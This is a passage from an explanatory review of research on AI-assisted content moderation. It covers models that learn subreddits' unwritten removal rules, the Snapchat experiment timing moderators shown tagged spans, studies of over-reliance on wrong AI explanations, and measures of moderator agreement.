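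P(removed) = softmax(PAT(piece 1) + PAT(piece 2))

Softmax converts the two totals into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, the comment "You asked a stupid question" can be split into "a stupid" and "You asked … question". Suppose that the score for removal is 2.0 points higher than the score for keeping in the first part, and 0.5 points lower in the second. (These numbers are invented.) The total for removal is then 1.5 points higher, which gives a probability of removal of 0.82.

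During training, the model adjusts its scores to match the moderators' decisions. The cuts fall in random places, so it has to learn scores that work for both short and long phrases. Afterwards the researchers can give it "a stupid" alone, and the difference of 2.0 becomes a probability of 0.88.

They collected high-scoring phrases of one to nine words from 60 subreddits and had each subreddit's model score all of them. Since half of the training comments had been removed, a score near 0.5 is neutral.

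| Expression | Average | r/politics | r/Games | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| "Tesla" | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| "holy shit" | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

"Russian" has a high score in r/politics because users there accused each other of being Russian spies. A moderator could reasonably remove such an accusation under a civility rule, but someone who read only "Be civil" would not guess that "Russian" was a warning sign.

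The same rule can also be stricter in one subreddit than in another. Direct insults such as "you are an idiot" had an average score of 0.84. Phrases typical of unwanted personal advice, such as "get your", averaged 0.57 and scored much lower in one subreddit. The researchers suggest that directness that would seem intrusive elsewhere is welcome in advice forums.

### How far the written rules predict removals

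The researchers then compared BERT, trained on each subreddit's removals, with ChatGPT, given either the subreddit's name or its written rules. The average F1 scores over 97 subreddits were 0.81 for BERT, 0.70 for ChatGPT with the name and 0.68 for ChatGPT with the rules. PAT scored 0.80 when it used both pieces of a comment and 0.69 when it averaged the scores of three-word phrases, so short expressions capture only part of what moderators react to.

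The table shows five subreddits that the researchers selected because BERT did much better there than ChatGPT.

| Subreddit | ChatGPT with the name | ChatGPT with the rules | BERT trained on removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/fantasyfootball | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| r/Games | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| r/conspiracy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| r/DIY | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| r/churning | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

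The rules helped in all five subreddits, most of all in r/fantasyfootball, but past removals helped much more. The researchers conclude that moderators' criteria for specific rules often can't be inferred from the official text.

Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment when it was given the subreddit's name, but judge whether the text was prohibited when it was given the rules. The rules may also be newer than the removals, as in PluRule. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since this test, although a newer model would still have only the written rules.

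Some criteria that look unwritten may come from written rules. In r/fantasyfootball, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal, possibly because moderators were enforcing the forum's ban on separate threads about a user's own team. The researchers could not check this because the data does not show which thread each comment was in.

The evidence from r/Games is more suggestive. Comments naming certain games and companies had high scores, and the researchers read them and found that moderators had often removed criticism of a company. Neither "Be civil" nor a ban on low-quality comments obviously covers such criticism.

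### Comments that mention "mod"

The best-known candidate for an unwritten rule in this data is a ban on talking about the moderators. The word "mod" scored 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.18 to 0.99, and scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. To test whether the models were reacting to complaints or to the word itself, the researchers had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a mod without criticising anyone. Of the 60 subreddit models, 16 marked all 50 for removal.

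The researchers then counted real comments and found that in 34 per cent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 80 per cent of the dataset's comments containing "mod".

The 80 per cent removal rate for comments about moderators in a third of large subreddits probably overstates how often such comments are removed on Reddit itself. Half of the comments in the dataset are removals, whereas the researchers put the usual share on Reddit at about 5 per cent, or one removed comment for every 19 kept. If they calculated the 80 per cent within their balanced data, as they appear to have done, it means four removed comments for every one kept. On Reddit, the ratio would be about four removed for every 19 kept, or a removal rate of 17 per cent, which is still more than three times the usual rate.

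It also does not prove that the criterion is unwritten. A subreddit may have a rule that complaints about moderation belong in private messages, and the researchers do not report checking the rule lists for one. Many of the removed comments may also have been abusive. The researchers suggest that users often mention moderators sarcastically, and that the models may have learned this pattern. In forums about video games, "mod" can also mean a modification to a game, which might explain some of the low scores.

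### What to report when no written rule fits

Suppose the baking forum's moderators have removed almost every comment that mentions them, although none of the four rules forbids it. A member asks, "Could a mod pin the guide to gluten-free flour?" A system trained on past removals would probably flag this. It could report the flag in several ways:

| Report to the moderator | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
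| "Rule 1: Be civil" | No, because the comment insults nobody |
| "No rule broken" | Yes about the rules, but it hides why the system reacted |
| "No written rule fits. Moderators removed 46 of the last 50 comments containing 'mod'." | Yes about both the rules and past practice |

The third report is the most useful to the moderators because it shows them a habit they may not have noticed. They can then write a rule, stop removing such comments, or look more closely. The report should include a few of the 46 comments, since a word can predict removal without being the reason for it. If most of those comments were insults, the moderators were applying rule 1, and the system had wrongly treated the word as the reason for removal.

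A system can report this only if its designers let it answer "none". ModQ and PluRule include that option, but MoMoE's training data does not for removed comments. A model trained on that data would learn to name a rule for the question about the flour guide, and "Be civil" would be an obvious choice.

Rules Hub, which begins with the written rules, would presumably leave the question alone. The moderators could still remove it by hand.

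### Exposing arbitrary removals, or excusing them

A gap between written rules and practice is not always a fault. Ethnographers who study online communities describe moderation as a social process in which people interpret context, weigh consequences and use the rules as flexible tools. A moderator of a baking community might leave up the comment "Anything with the gluten-free symbol is fine for your son". The comment breaks rule 3 if the rule is read strictly, but the moderator may decide that it is helpful and harmless.

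Reddit has recognised that moderators need more than a list of rules. In March 2026 it announced a training queue in which new moderators practise on real examples from their own subreddit. Experienced moderators can attach explanations to the difficult examples, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports.

Rules Hub may lead moderators to write down some of this knowledge. If it keeps flagging comments about the gluten-free symbol, the baking moderators can add an exception to rule 3, which members can then read. But moderators have little reason to publish a criterion that would embarrass them, such as a ban on mentioning moderators, when they can still enforce it by hand.

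A platform could respond by requiring a rule label for every removal, including manual ones. A moderator who removed the question about the flour guide would have to pick one of the four rules or admit that none applied. If a forum recorded "no rule fits" for a fifth of its removals, its members would have good grounds to ask for clearer rules. But a moderator can avoid this by choosing a broad rule such as "Be civil". The removal would look normal in the statistics, and the commenter would receive a false reason where they might otherwise have received none.

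Another Reddit tool could make a false reason easier to give. Since March 2026, Reddit has shown moderators AI-suggested removal reasons when they remove a post or comment. The software picks reasons that suit the content from the subreddit's existing list. Reddit says this mainly helps communities with very long lists. The complaints PiunikaWeb found were about clutter, especially on phones, and one moderator called the suggestions "AI crap I have to scroll past".

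A more serious concern seems to be that the software looks for a fitting reason only after the moderator has decided to remove the comment, much as the models in the Bluesky study looked for a passage after they had decided. The suggestion saves some scrolling for a moderator who is enforcing a written rule, but it just as easily gives a respectable reason to one who is merely annoyed.

Reddit could measure this risk by running the tool on comments that moderators had approved and counting how often it still suggested a reason for removal. If it nearly always did, moderators could use it as an excuse to remove almost anything, but a tool that often found no fitting reason might lead them to reconsider a removal.

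Naming the rule a comment broke exposes a bad removal only if someone other than the remover compares the comment with that rule. Lemmy's public moderation log lets anyone do this, but a subreddit's log is private unless its moderators publish it.

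## Whether naming the rule speeds up professional moderators: the Snapchat experiment

Kath and colleagues list speed as the first benefit they expect from explanations, since a moderator who can see which rule a comment may break should, in theory, need less time to decide. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested this by timing 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Showing them the rule made no measurable difference to their speed, but marking the offending words in the post, with a label for each, cut the average decision time by 1.34 seconds.

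### How tagged spans connect words to a rule

A tagged span is a highlighted span labelled with the part of the rule that its words match. The method comes from *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022), which divides a hate speech policy into rules and each rule into parts. The rule against dehumanising comparisons has three parts, and a post breaks it only if its words match all three.

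| Part of the rule | "Immigrants are parasites" | "Artists are parasites" |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Immigrants" | "Artists" |
| Protected characteristic | "Immigrants" | (none) |
| Dehumanising comparison | "are parasites" | "are parasites" |
| **Does it break the rule?** | **Yes** | **No** |

The second post is insulting, but the policy protects characteristics such as race, religion and immigration status, not professions. Plain highlighting would mark the same kind of words in both posts, whereas the tags show what is missing from the second. Another tag, "negative stance", covers posts that quote a hateful opinion to reject it. Such posts don't break the rule even when the three parts are present.

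The baking forum could treat its rule on medical advice in the same way. The rule has two parts, an illness or allergy and advice on what is safe to eat. In the sourdough reply, "coeliacs" matches the first part and "Sourdough is safe" matches the second. "Sourdough is safe for toddlers" would match only the second. But somebody has to divide up every rule by hand, and some rules, such as one requiring every post to include an otter, are broken by leaving something out, so there are no words to tag.

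Calabrese, Ross and Lapata used their scheme to build PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 English posts in which crowdworkers marked the spans. An expert reviewed half of the annotations and approved more than 90 per cent in nearly every category. People wrote the posts for an earlier dataset to fool a hate speech classifier, not as part of ordinary conversations. Many of the harmless posts therefore meet all but one part of a rule, like the post about artists.

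### Three displays and 2,400 posts

The Snapchat moderators judged posts from PLEAD in three displays:

- the post alone;
- the post with the text of the rule it was said to break;
- the post with tagged spans and a legend naming the tags.

The moderators decided only whether each post violated Snapchat's policy. They knew the researchers were timing them. None was a new hire, and all had reviewed abusive language before, although most usually handled posts that combine text with images or video.

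Each moderator judged 800 posts in each display and never saw the same post twice. The researchers divided the posts into three blocks and rotated them so that an unusually easy block couldn't make one display look faster. About a third of the moderators saw a given block in each display. The researchers also varied the order of the displays, because people speed up with practice. Eight moderators started with the post alone, eight with the rule and nine with the tagged spans.

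The explanations came from PLEAD's human annotations, since the researchers wanted to measure what good explanations could do and thought that the best available model made too many mistakes. They did add some errors to keep the task realistic. In each display:

- 80 per cent of the posts broke the policy and had a correct explanation;
- 10 per cent broke the policy but had a wrong explanation;
- 10 per cent were harmless but had an explanation that presented them as violations.

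One explanation in five was therefore wrong. In one harmless post, a woman quoted an insult against women and answered it with "Shut up". The researchers deleted the "negative stance" tag from those two words, and the remaining tags made the post look hateful.

### The effect on decision time

Comparing simple averages would have been risky because the moderators worked at very different speeds. With the post alone, the fastest took 6.58 seconds per post on average and the slowest 45.03. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the display while giving each moderator a separate baseline:

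decision time = moderator's baseline + effect of post length + effect of the display + unexplained variation

They fitted this model with and without the term for the display, and checked whether the term improved the fit by more than chance would explain. They compared the display showing only the post with the one showing the rule, and then with the one showing the tagged spans.

| | Rule shown | Tagged spans shown |
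|---|---|---|
| Change in decision time | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Standard error | 0.32 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
| p-value | .94 | below .001 |
| Moderators significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| No significant change | 13 | 13 |
| Moderators significantly slower | 7 | 3 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no real effect. For the rule it is .94, so chance alone would usually produce a difference this large. The standard error measures the uncertainty of an estimate, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. The rule therefore probably sped moderators up or slowed them down by no more than about 0.6 seconds, so it is unlikely to have saved as much time as the spans did.

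The average decision took 18.14 seconds, so 1.34 seconds is a saving of 7.4 per cent. In an eight-hour shift without breaks (28,800 seconds), a moderator would judge about 1,590 posts at the normal speed and about 1,710 with tagged spans. Allowing for two standard errors, the gain is between 65 and 195 posts. A moderator who judged only the usual 1,590 posts with tagged spans would finish about 35 minutes early.

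The uncertainty is probably greater than this for other moderators. The model gives each moderator their own baseline but assumes that the spans change everyone's time by the same number of seconds. In fact, some moderators sped up, some slowed down and about half did not change significantly. Slow moderators can also affect an average in seconds more than fast ones, because a 7.4 per cent reduction would be half a second for the fastest moderator and more than three seconds for the slowest.

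### Why the rule may not have helped

After the experiment, the researchers asked the moderators how they had used the explanations.

| | Rule | Tagged spans |
|---|---|---|
| Used them consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at them only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored them | 12% | 8% |

The moderators knew Snapchat's policy well, so they learned little from the text of a rule. They still had to find the words in the post that broke the rule, and the tagged spans helped them do that. When asked which display they preferred, 84 per cent chose the spans, 8 per cent chose the rule and 8 per cent had no preference.

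The rule was also less informative here than it would be on most forums, because all the explanations concerned hate speech and the rule only identified which kind, such as a threat or a dehumanising comparison. The moderators also did not have to name the rule themselves. A moderator who has to select a removal reason from a menu, or quote a rule to the commenter, might save time with a rule label even if the decision takes just as long.

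A benefit in difficult cases also might not show up in an average over 800 posts. Kath and colleagues describe a division of labour in which human experts decide the hard cases and a language model gives its reasons mainly for those. Most of the moderators said they used the rule similarly, looking at it only when they were unsure. The researchers did not time those posts separately. If the rule saved ten seconds on one post in fifty, the average saving would be only 0.2 seconds, too little for this experiment to detect.

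The experiment also can't show whether the tagged spans saved time by highlighting words or by labelling them, because no display had highlights without labels. If highlighting alone accounts for the 1.34 seconds saved, a simpler system that doesn't divide rules into parts might work just as well.

### Practice and accuracy

The spans slowed down three moderators, all of whom had started with that display. Nearly half of the 25 moderators said the posts differed in topic, slang and abbreviations from those they usually moderate, so they probably needed time to adjust. The researchers discarded each moderator's first 20 posts in every display, but this may not have been enough.

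Of the nine moderators who started with the spans, two were significantly faster with them and three were slower. Of the other 16, seven were faster and none was slower. Moderators got faster with practice, which made the spans look worse for those who started with them and better for those who saw them last. The counts therefore mix the effect of the spans with the effect of practice.

But practice is unlikely to explain the average saving. The spans came first slightly more often than the other displays, which should have put them at a small disadvantage. Showing the rule did not save a similar amount of time, though its place in the order also varied, and some moderators were slower with the rule even when they saw it last.

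The moderators decided faster without a significant loss of accuracy, but accuracy was a weak test in this experiment. When they saw only the post, the moderators scored between 73 and 92 per cent. Since 90 per cent of the posts broke the policy, a moderator who answered "violation" every time would have scored 90. The correct answers were also based on crowdworkers' annotations, whereas platforms normally treat their professional moderators' decisions as the standard. A moderator with a low score may therefore have disagreed with the annotations without being wrong.

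Accuracy also held up on the posts with wrong explanations, although wrong explanations have misled crowdworkers in other research. Half of these posts could hardly have revealed such an effect, because they did break the policy and the wrong explanation still presented them as violations. A moderator who trusted it would have made the right decision for the wrong reason, and on a real platform might have passed that reason on to the post's author. Only the harmless posts, 80 per moderator in each display, tested whether an explanation could lead a moderator to a wrong decision.

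### Whether a model can produce the spans

In 2022, the best model for producing tagged spans had a production F1 of 52.96 per cent. This score measures how well the pieces of a model's explanation match those of the human annotation. The explanation for "Immigrants are parasites" has four pieces: the rule with its list of three parts, and the words that fill each part. If a model marks "parasites" instead of "are parasites" but gets everything else right, three of the four pieces match, and its production F1 for that post is 75 per cent.

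This score counts pieces of explanations, and some mismatches are trivial, so it doesn't mean that the model would give wrong explanations half the time, which was Calabrese and colleagues' worry. By a stricter measure, the model reproduced the entire annotation for only 13.9 per cent of posts. Human annotators didn't agree exactly either. On harmless posts, one annotator's spans had a production F1 of 61.5 per cent against the others' and matched them completely for only 21.6 per cent of posts, often because annotators had marked different but equally valid phrases.

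Other errors would mislead a moderator. The 2022 model first found the spans, then applied fixed rules to them to decide whether the post broke the policy. Its explanation was therefore part of how it reached the decision, unlike the quotations in the Bluesky study, which the models supplied afterwards. The spans were still sometimes wrong. For a post about keeping foxes away from pets, the model gave the target as "apes", a word not in the post. When a post mentioned several groups, it sometimes attached the insult to the wrong one. It also struggled with replies to hate speech that criticised the speaker.

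Later models do better. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B on PLEAD.

| Model | Production F1 | Whole explanation matches |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2022 | 53.0% | 13.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 21.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.9% | 25.7% |

These scores apply to posts similar to those in the training data. The researchers also built a test with new combinations of groups and phrases, some of which were not in the training data. On this test, Gemma's production F1 fell to 23 per cent. It rose to 45 per cent when they replaced three-quarters of its training data with artificial posts that paired every group equally often with every kind of insult. Even then, only 6 per cent of its explanations matched completely.

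In a simpler experiment on threats alone, Gemma recognised "should be shot" as a threat in one post but missed it in another, which reported the phrase as something some people believe. It had learned the phrase together with its usual context. An expert who checked a sample from the test of new combinations found that only about 70 per cent of the posts correctly reflected their intended annotations. Both models are small and date from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

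The Snapchat moderators had correct explanations for 80 per cent of posts, an accuracy the researchers considered beyond any model available in 2024. The saving of 1.34 seconds is therefore an estimate for a better system than any that existed then. Some moderators complained about the errors. The researchers tested only one error rate, so we don't know how inaccurate the spans could become before moderators stopped using them or lost time correcting them.

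### An earlier attempt with Slovak news comments

Researchers expected highlighting to save moderators time well before the Snapchat experiment. *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models* (Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2018) used more than 20 million comments from a large Slovak news discussion platform. When the platform's moderators removed a comment, they chose the reasons from a fixed list. The researchers trained one model to detect comments removed for insults, racism, profanity or spam, and a second system to highlight the offending words.

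Nobody had marked the offending words in the training comments, so the second system had to learn them indirectly. One part selected words from a comment, and another tried to judge the comment from those words alone. Training reduced the total of three penalties:

penalty = error of the judgement + λ₁ × number of selected words + λ₂ × number of switches between selected and unselected words

The first term rewards selecting words that are enough for a correct judgement. The second keeps the selection short, and the third favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. The researchers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by hand. Training often failed because the system selected every word or none, and the researchers then had to restart it.

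The best versions highlighted 10 to 15 per cent of the words. In 100 comments that the researchers had marked by hand, nearly 90 per cent of the highlighted words were among those marked. This measures whether the highlights look right to a person. The second system could make its judgement from the highlighted words alone, but a separate model had flagged the comment, possibly because of something else. The moderators would also have seen no rule label, even though the training data contained the reasons for removal.

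Švec and colleagues argued that moderators could read the highlighted part instead of the whole comment, and wrote that a user study was under way to confirm the gain in speed. They reported no timings. The Snapchat moderators later said that they used the spans as a guide but still read the posts for context, and that they saw no way to redesign the spans to make decisions faster.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

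Experiments with working moderators are still rare. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) reports that much of the research on AI and moderation has to rely on substitutes such as hypothetical scenarios and artificial examples. The study compared the decisions of professional moderators, a platform's AI system and 863 users on real comments, but did not test explanations or speed. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews earlier research and identifies 14 factors that affect whether people have a meaningful role in partly automated moderation. It concludes that researchers do not yet understand well enough what determines the quality of decisions made this way.

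The experiment closest to Snapchat's, *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), used 100 participants from Clickworker, a website for short paid tasks. Each participant judged about 63 posts in one of several displays. Some saw highlights marking the author's intent, such as a threat or an insult, and others saw the same kind of highlights on random words.

| Display | Accuracy | Time per decision |
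|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | 27.0 seconds |
| Highlighted intent | 79% | 33.3 seconds |
| Random highlights labelled as intent | 66% | 38.3 seconds |

The highlights made these participants more accurate but slower, whereas the Snapchat moderators became faster without a significant change in accuracy. Experience is one possible explanation. The professionals may already have known what to look for and used the tags to find it, while the crowdworkers may have used the highlights to learn what counted as hate speech.

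The extra six seconds may also come partly from the design, because participants who saw highlights had to rate how helpful they were, and those who saw none had nothing to rate. The random highlights allow a fairer comparison, because participants had to rate them too. Participants were five seconds faster with meaningful highlights than with random ones, and their accuracy rose by 13 percentage points. Carvallo and colleagues used only posts on which at least four of five senior moderators had agreed, and a moderator's queue would contain more doubtful cases.

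Working moderators' accounts suggest that poor explanations slow them down. In The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), 12 of 13 moderators interviewed by Bloomberg said that the tools their employers supplied made their jobs harder. One said that the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80 per cent of the time and added, "We don't even look at them." Another, who takes the time to correct such errors, described a system that marked the low fuel gauge in a video of a dashboard when it should have marked the speedometer, which showed 200 kilometres per hour. Thirteen interviews can't show how common the problem is, but the conditions these moderators describe are very different from those of an experiment in which 80 per cent of the explanations were correct.

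Meta replaced roughly half of its human moderation requests with language models in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta says that its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, but employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) say that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. If software takes over the easy posts, the remaining moderators will see a larger share of difficult ones. The Snapchat moderators said that their uncertainty usually came from slang, unfamiliar symbols and missing cultural context. Tagged spans do not explain any of these, and the researchers suggest adding free-text explanations for complex posts, which they expect to improve accuracy but not speed.

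### Volunteers, new staff and long lists of rules

The time saved at Snapchat would matter little to most volunteers. A Reddit moderator with 150 comments in the queue would finish a little over three minutes earlier. Reddit moderators also often leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation or check a user's history, and they would still need to do so if they were shown the rule or a tagged span.

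Naming the rule could help volunteers more than it helped Snapchat's staff. Someone who moderates several subreddits has to remember several lists of rules, and the list for r/AskHistorians alone has 23. New moderators, or experienced ones whose forum has just rewritten its rules, may have to look up the rules before they can decide. Calabrese and colleagues expected explanations to have a larger effect on people who had only recently learned a policy. They didn't test anyone like this, so their result for naming the rule does not show that rule labels are useless to beginners.

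Wrong labels could cancel out the benefit. A new moderator of the baking forum who saw "Be civil" attached to the sourdough reply would have to read that rule, see that it does not apply, and search the list for the right one. This would probably take longer than starting with the list. GPT-5.2 chose the right rule for only about 43 per cent of violating comments in PluRule. A fair test for volunteers would therefore have to use a model's real labels, including the wrong ones, and time the moderators until they had chosen both an action and a rule.

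## What wrong explanations do to human judgement and consistency

Besides wasting a moderator's time, a wrong rule label may mislead them into removing a harmless comment or giving the commenter the wrong reason. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means following a system's output even when it is wrong.

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether free-text explanations have this effect. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its writing is mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still the most direct test of how a persuasive wrong explanation changes a reader's verdict.

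### Explanations for both answers

The researchers took 100 tweets from a dataset in which three people had labelled each tweet as hateful or normal. All three had agreed on 50 of the tweets and split two to one on the other 50, so half the sample was deliberately difficult.

For each tweet, the researchers asked GPT-3 to explain why it was hateful and, separately, why it was not, so one of the two explanations always supported the wrong verdict. They collected a short version and a longer, step-by-step version of each explanation. They also asked GPT-3 for the tweet's context without mentioning hate.

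They then recruited 2,400 people in the United States through two websites that offer short paid tasks. Participants rated how hateful a tweet was, from 1 to 5. Some saw no explanation, some saw one, and some saw the explanations for both verdicts side by side. Three people rated each tweet in each of eight displays, which works out to one tweet per participant.

The table shows the average ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the ratings without an explanation.

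| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful (short) | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful (short) | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Both (short) | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Why it is hateful (step by step) | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Why it is not hateful (step by step) | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Both (step by step) | 3.13 | 4.11 |

The short wrong explanations moved the ratings by 0.4 to 0.5 points in the wrong direction. The longer wrong explanations had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had to generate convoluted arguments for the longer ones, and that readers found these arguments unsound.

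Readers could not always tell which explanation was wrong. For non-hateful tweets, they rated the short wrong explanation as more persuasive (3.37 out of 5) than the short correct one (3.03). Many of these tweets contained slurs, so it was probably easier to write a convincing accusation than a convincing defence.

### How much of the effect is chance

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of tweets. They turned the ratings into verdicts and counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority verdict of the three people who had seen an explanation differed from that of the three who had seen none. The figure therefore measures disagreement between the two groups, not how often verdicts were wrong according to the dataset.

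In one tweet, a user argued that Twitter should ban Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. Three people who saw no explanation rated it 2, 2 and 4, so the majority verdict was "not hateful". Three others read an explanation that the tweet downplayed the severity of Nazi ideology. They rated it 4, 1 and 4, which changed the verdict to "hateful", but in groups this small one unusual rater can change the result.

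Chance alone could produce a figure close to 20 per cent. Suppose each reader has an 80 per cent chance of giving the more common verdict on a tweet. The majority of three readers then gives that verdict with a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.896. Without any explanation, two separate groups would reach different verdicts on 2 × 0.896 × 0.104, or about 19 per cent, of tweets. Wang and colleagues did not have a second group without explanations, so they could not measure how much of their figure was due to chance. The average ratings are stronger evidence because they moved in the direction of the explanation.

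The researchers recommend showing the explanations for both verdicts, because average ratings hardly changed when people saw both. With short explanations, the verdicts still changed for many tweets. The step-by-step pair did better, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who saw it did not scroll to the end. A volunteer with 150 comments in the queue would have to read about 26,000 words of explanation.

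### Over-reliance on newer systems

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with a newer model, which may well write more convincing explanations. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated hate speech explanations from systems based on Claude and Llama models. The English and French explanations scored around 4 out of 5 or higher for quality and fluency, although some exaggerated how toxic a text was. These ratings do not show whether the explanations changed anyone's verdict.

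The closest recent experiment studied people who report posts, not moderators. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Participants had to choose the provision of German law that each post broke, which is similar to choosing a forum rule. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no help. Everyone who had help received one correct suggestion and one deliberately wrong one.

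| Help from the AI | Correct provision chosen when the AI was right | Correct provision chosen when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One provision with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several | 82.0% | 74.0% |

With the single suggestion, people were much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Sekwenz and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the group without help, so we can't tell whether a wrong suggestion was worse than none. Showing arguments on both sides greatly reduced this drop in accuracy, even though the wrong provision still had the stronger arguments. Decisions also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 204 for the single suggestion.

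If these percentages held in general, the single suggestion would produce more correct answers only if the AI was right more than about 86 per cent of the time. This threshold is approximate, because the difference between 86.7 and 82.0 per cent could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy at choosing rules in PluRule was far below it.

The most harmful errors suggested a provision similar to the correct one, such as the law on incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on incitement to hatred. Irrelevant provisions misled fewer people. This matters for rule labels because ModQ and GPT-5.2 also tend to confuse similar rules. If a comment breaks "Be kind to beginners", a moderator is less likely to notice the mistake when the label is "Be civil" than when it is "No self-promotion".

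Outside moderation, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether or not they were correct. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on wrong ones.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, explanations helped people catch errors on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants recovered from 47.5 per cent of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanation, and from 27.5 per cent when they saw only its answer. An LSAT question contains what a reader needs to check the reasoning, but whether a tweet is hateful often depends on context outside it. Rule labels probably fall in between. A moderator can reread "Do not insult other members" and see that it does not cover an insult to doctors, but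 cannot determine from any text what counts as "low quality".

### Why the Snapchat moderators were not misled

Wrong explanations did not significantly reduce the accuracy of Snapchat's professional moderators. The most obvious reason is that they were trained and knew the platform's policy well, while Wang and colleagues' participants had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech.

The kind of explanation may matter as much. A moderator can quickly compare a tagged span with the words around it, but the GPT-3 explanation about Nazi ideology made a claim about what the author meant, which they could not verify from the tweet alone. Carvallo and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this distinction. Highlights on random words barely changed the accuracy of their crowdworkers, who were not professionals. But random highlights do not support a particular verdict, so they may mislead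 less for that reason.

The moderators also had a chance to learn that the explanations were unreliable, because each moderator saw hundreds of them and one in five was wrong. Calabrese and colleagues edited the wrong ones by hand because they feared that obvious mistakes would lead moderators to ignore all the explanations. A participant who saw a single GPT-3 explanation could not learn how often such explanations were wrong.

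Finally, Calabrese and colleagues told the moderators to judge the post, not the explanation, while Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate the explanation too, which probably drew attention to it. Their sample also contained many more disputed posts. To find out which difference matters most, researchers could give professionals and crowdworkers the same posts with the same wrong explanations.

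### Three meanings of consistency

A moderation team can be consistent in three ways. Different moderators can make the same decision about a comment, one moderator can make the same decision about it again weeks later, and moderators who agree on a decision can give the same reason for it.

Suppose two moderators of the baking forum separately judge 100 comments. Both remove the same 30 and keep the same 50. Each moderator removes ten of the other 20 and keeps the ten that the other removes. They therefore agree on 80 per cent of the comments.

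Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each moderator removes 40 comments and keeps 60. If they chose at random in these proportions, they would both remove a comment 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both keep it 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chance agreement is therefore 52 per cent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

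Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can handle any number of people and missing judgements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In this example, it is 0.59.

Neither figure takes the reason into account. If the moderators cite different rules for 12 of the 30 comments they both remove, they agree on both decision and reason for only 18 removals and 50 approvals, or 68 per cent of the comments. One might remove "That loaf is a disgrace" under "Be civil" and the other under "Be kind to beginners", so the explanation the commenter receives depends on which moderator reviews the comment.

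Researchers rarely measure this kind of disagreement in moderation. In *From Triage to Impact* (2026), two annotators gave 81 per cent of Persian texts the same label in an initial sorting. They seem to have agreed less on which aspect of identity a text attacked (macro F1 of 0.51 between annotators), although F1 and percentage agreement are not directly comparable. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) studied a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. In about 13 per cent of items, people chose the same label but understood the text differently.

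### How much people disagree without explanations

An experiment on explanations needs a baseline for agreement, because people disagree even without explanations. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, had five annotators judge 1,500 comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports site. On average, two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of comments, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48 and the average Cohen's kappa 0.47.

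Agreement was about the same as in the baking example, but kappa was lower because only 22 per cent of the comments were rejected, so two people would agree about 66 per cent of the time by chance. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme case in which one annotator finds a single hateful post among 100 and another finds none. They agree on 99 per cent of the posts, but kappa is zero. Studies should therefore report both percentage agreement and a measure corrected for chance.

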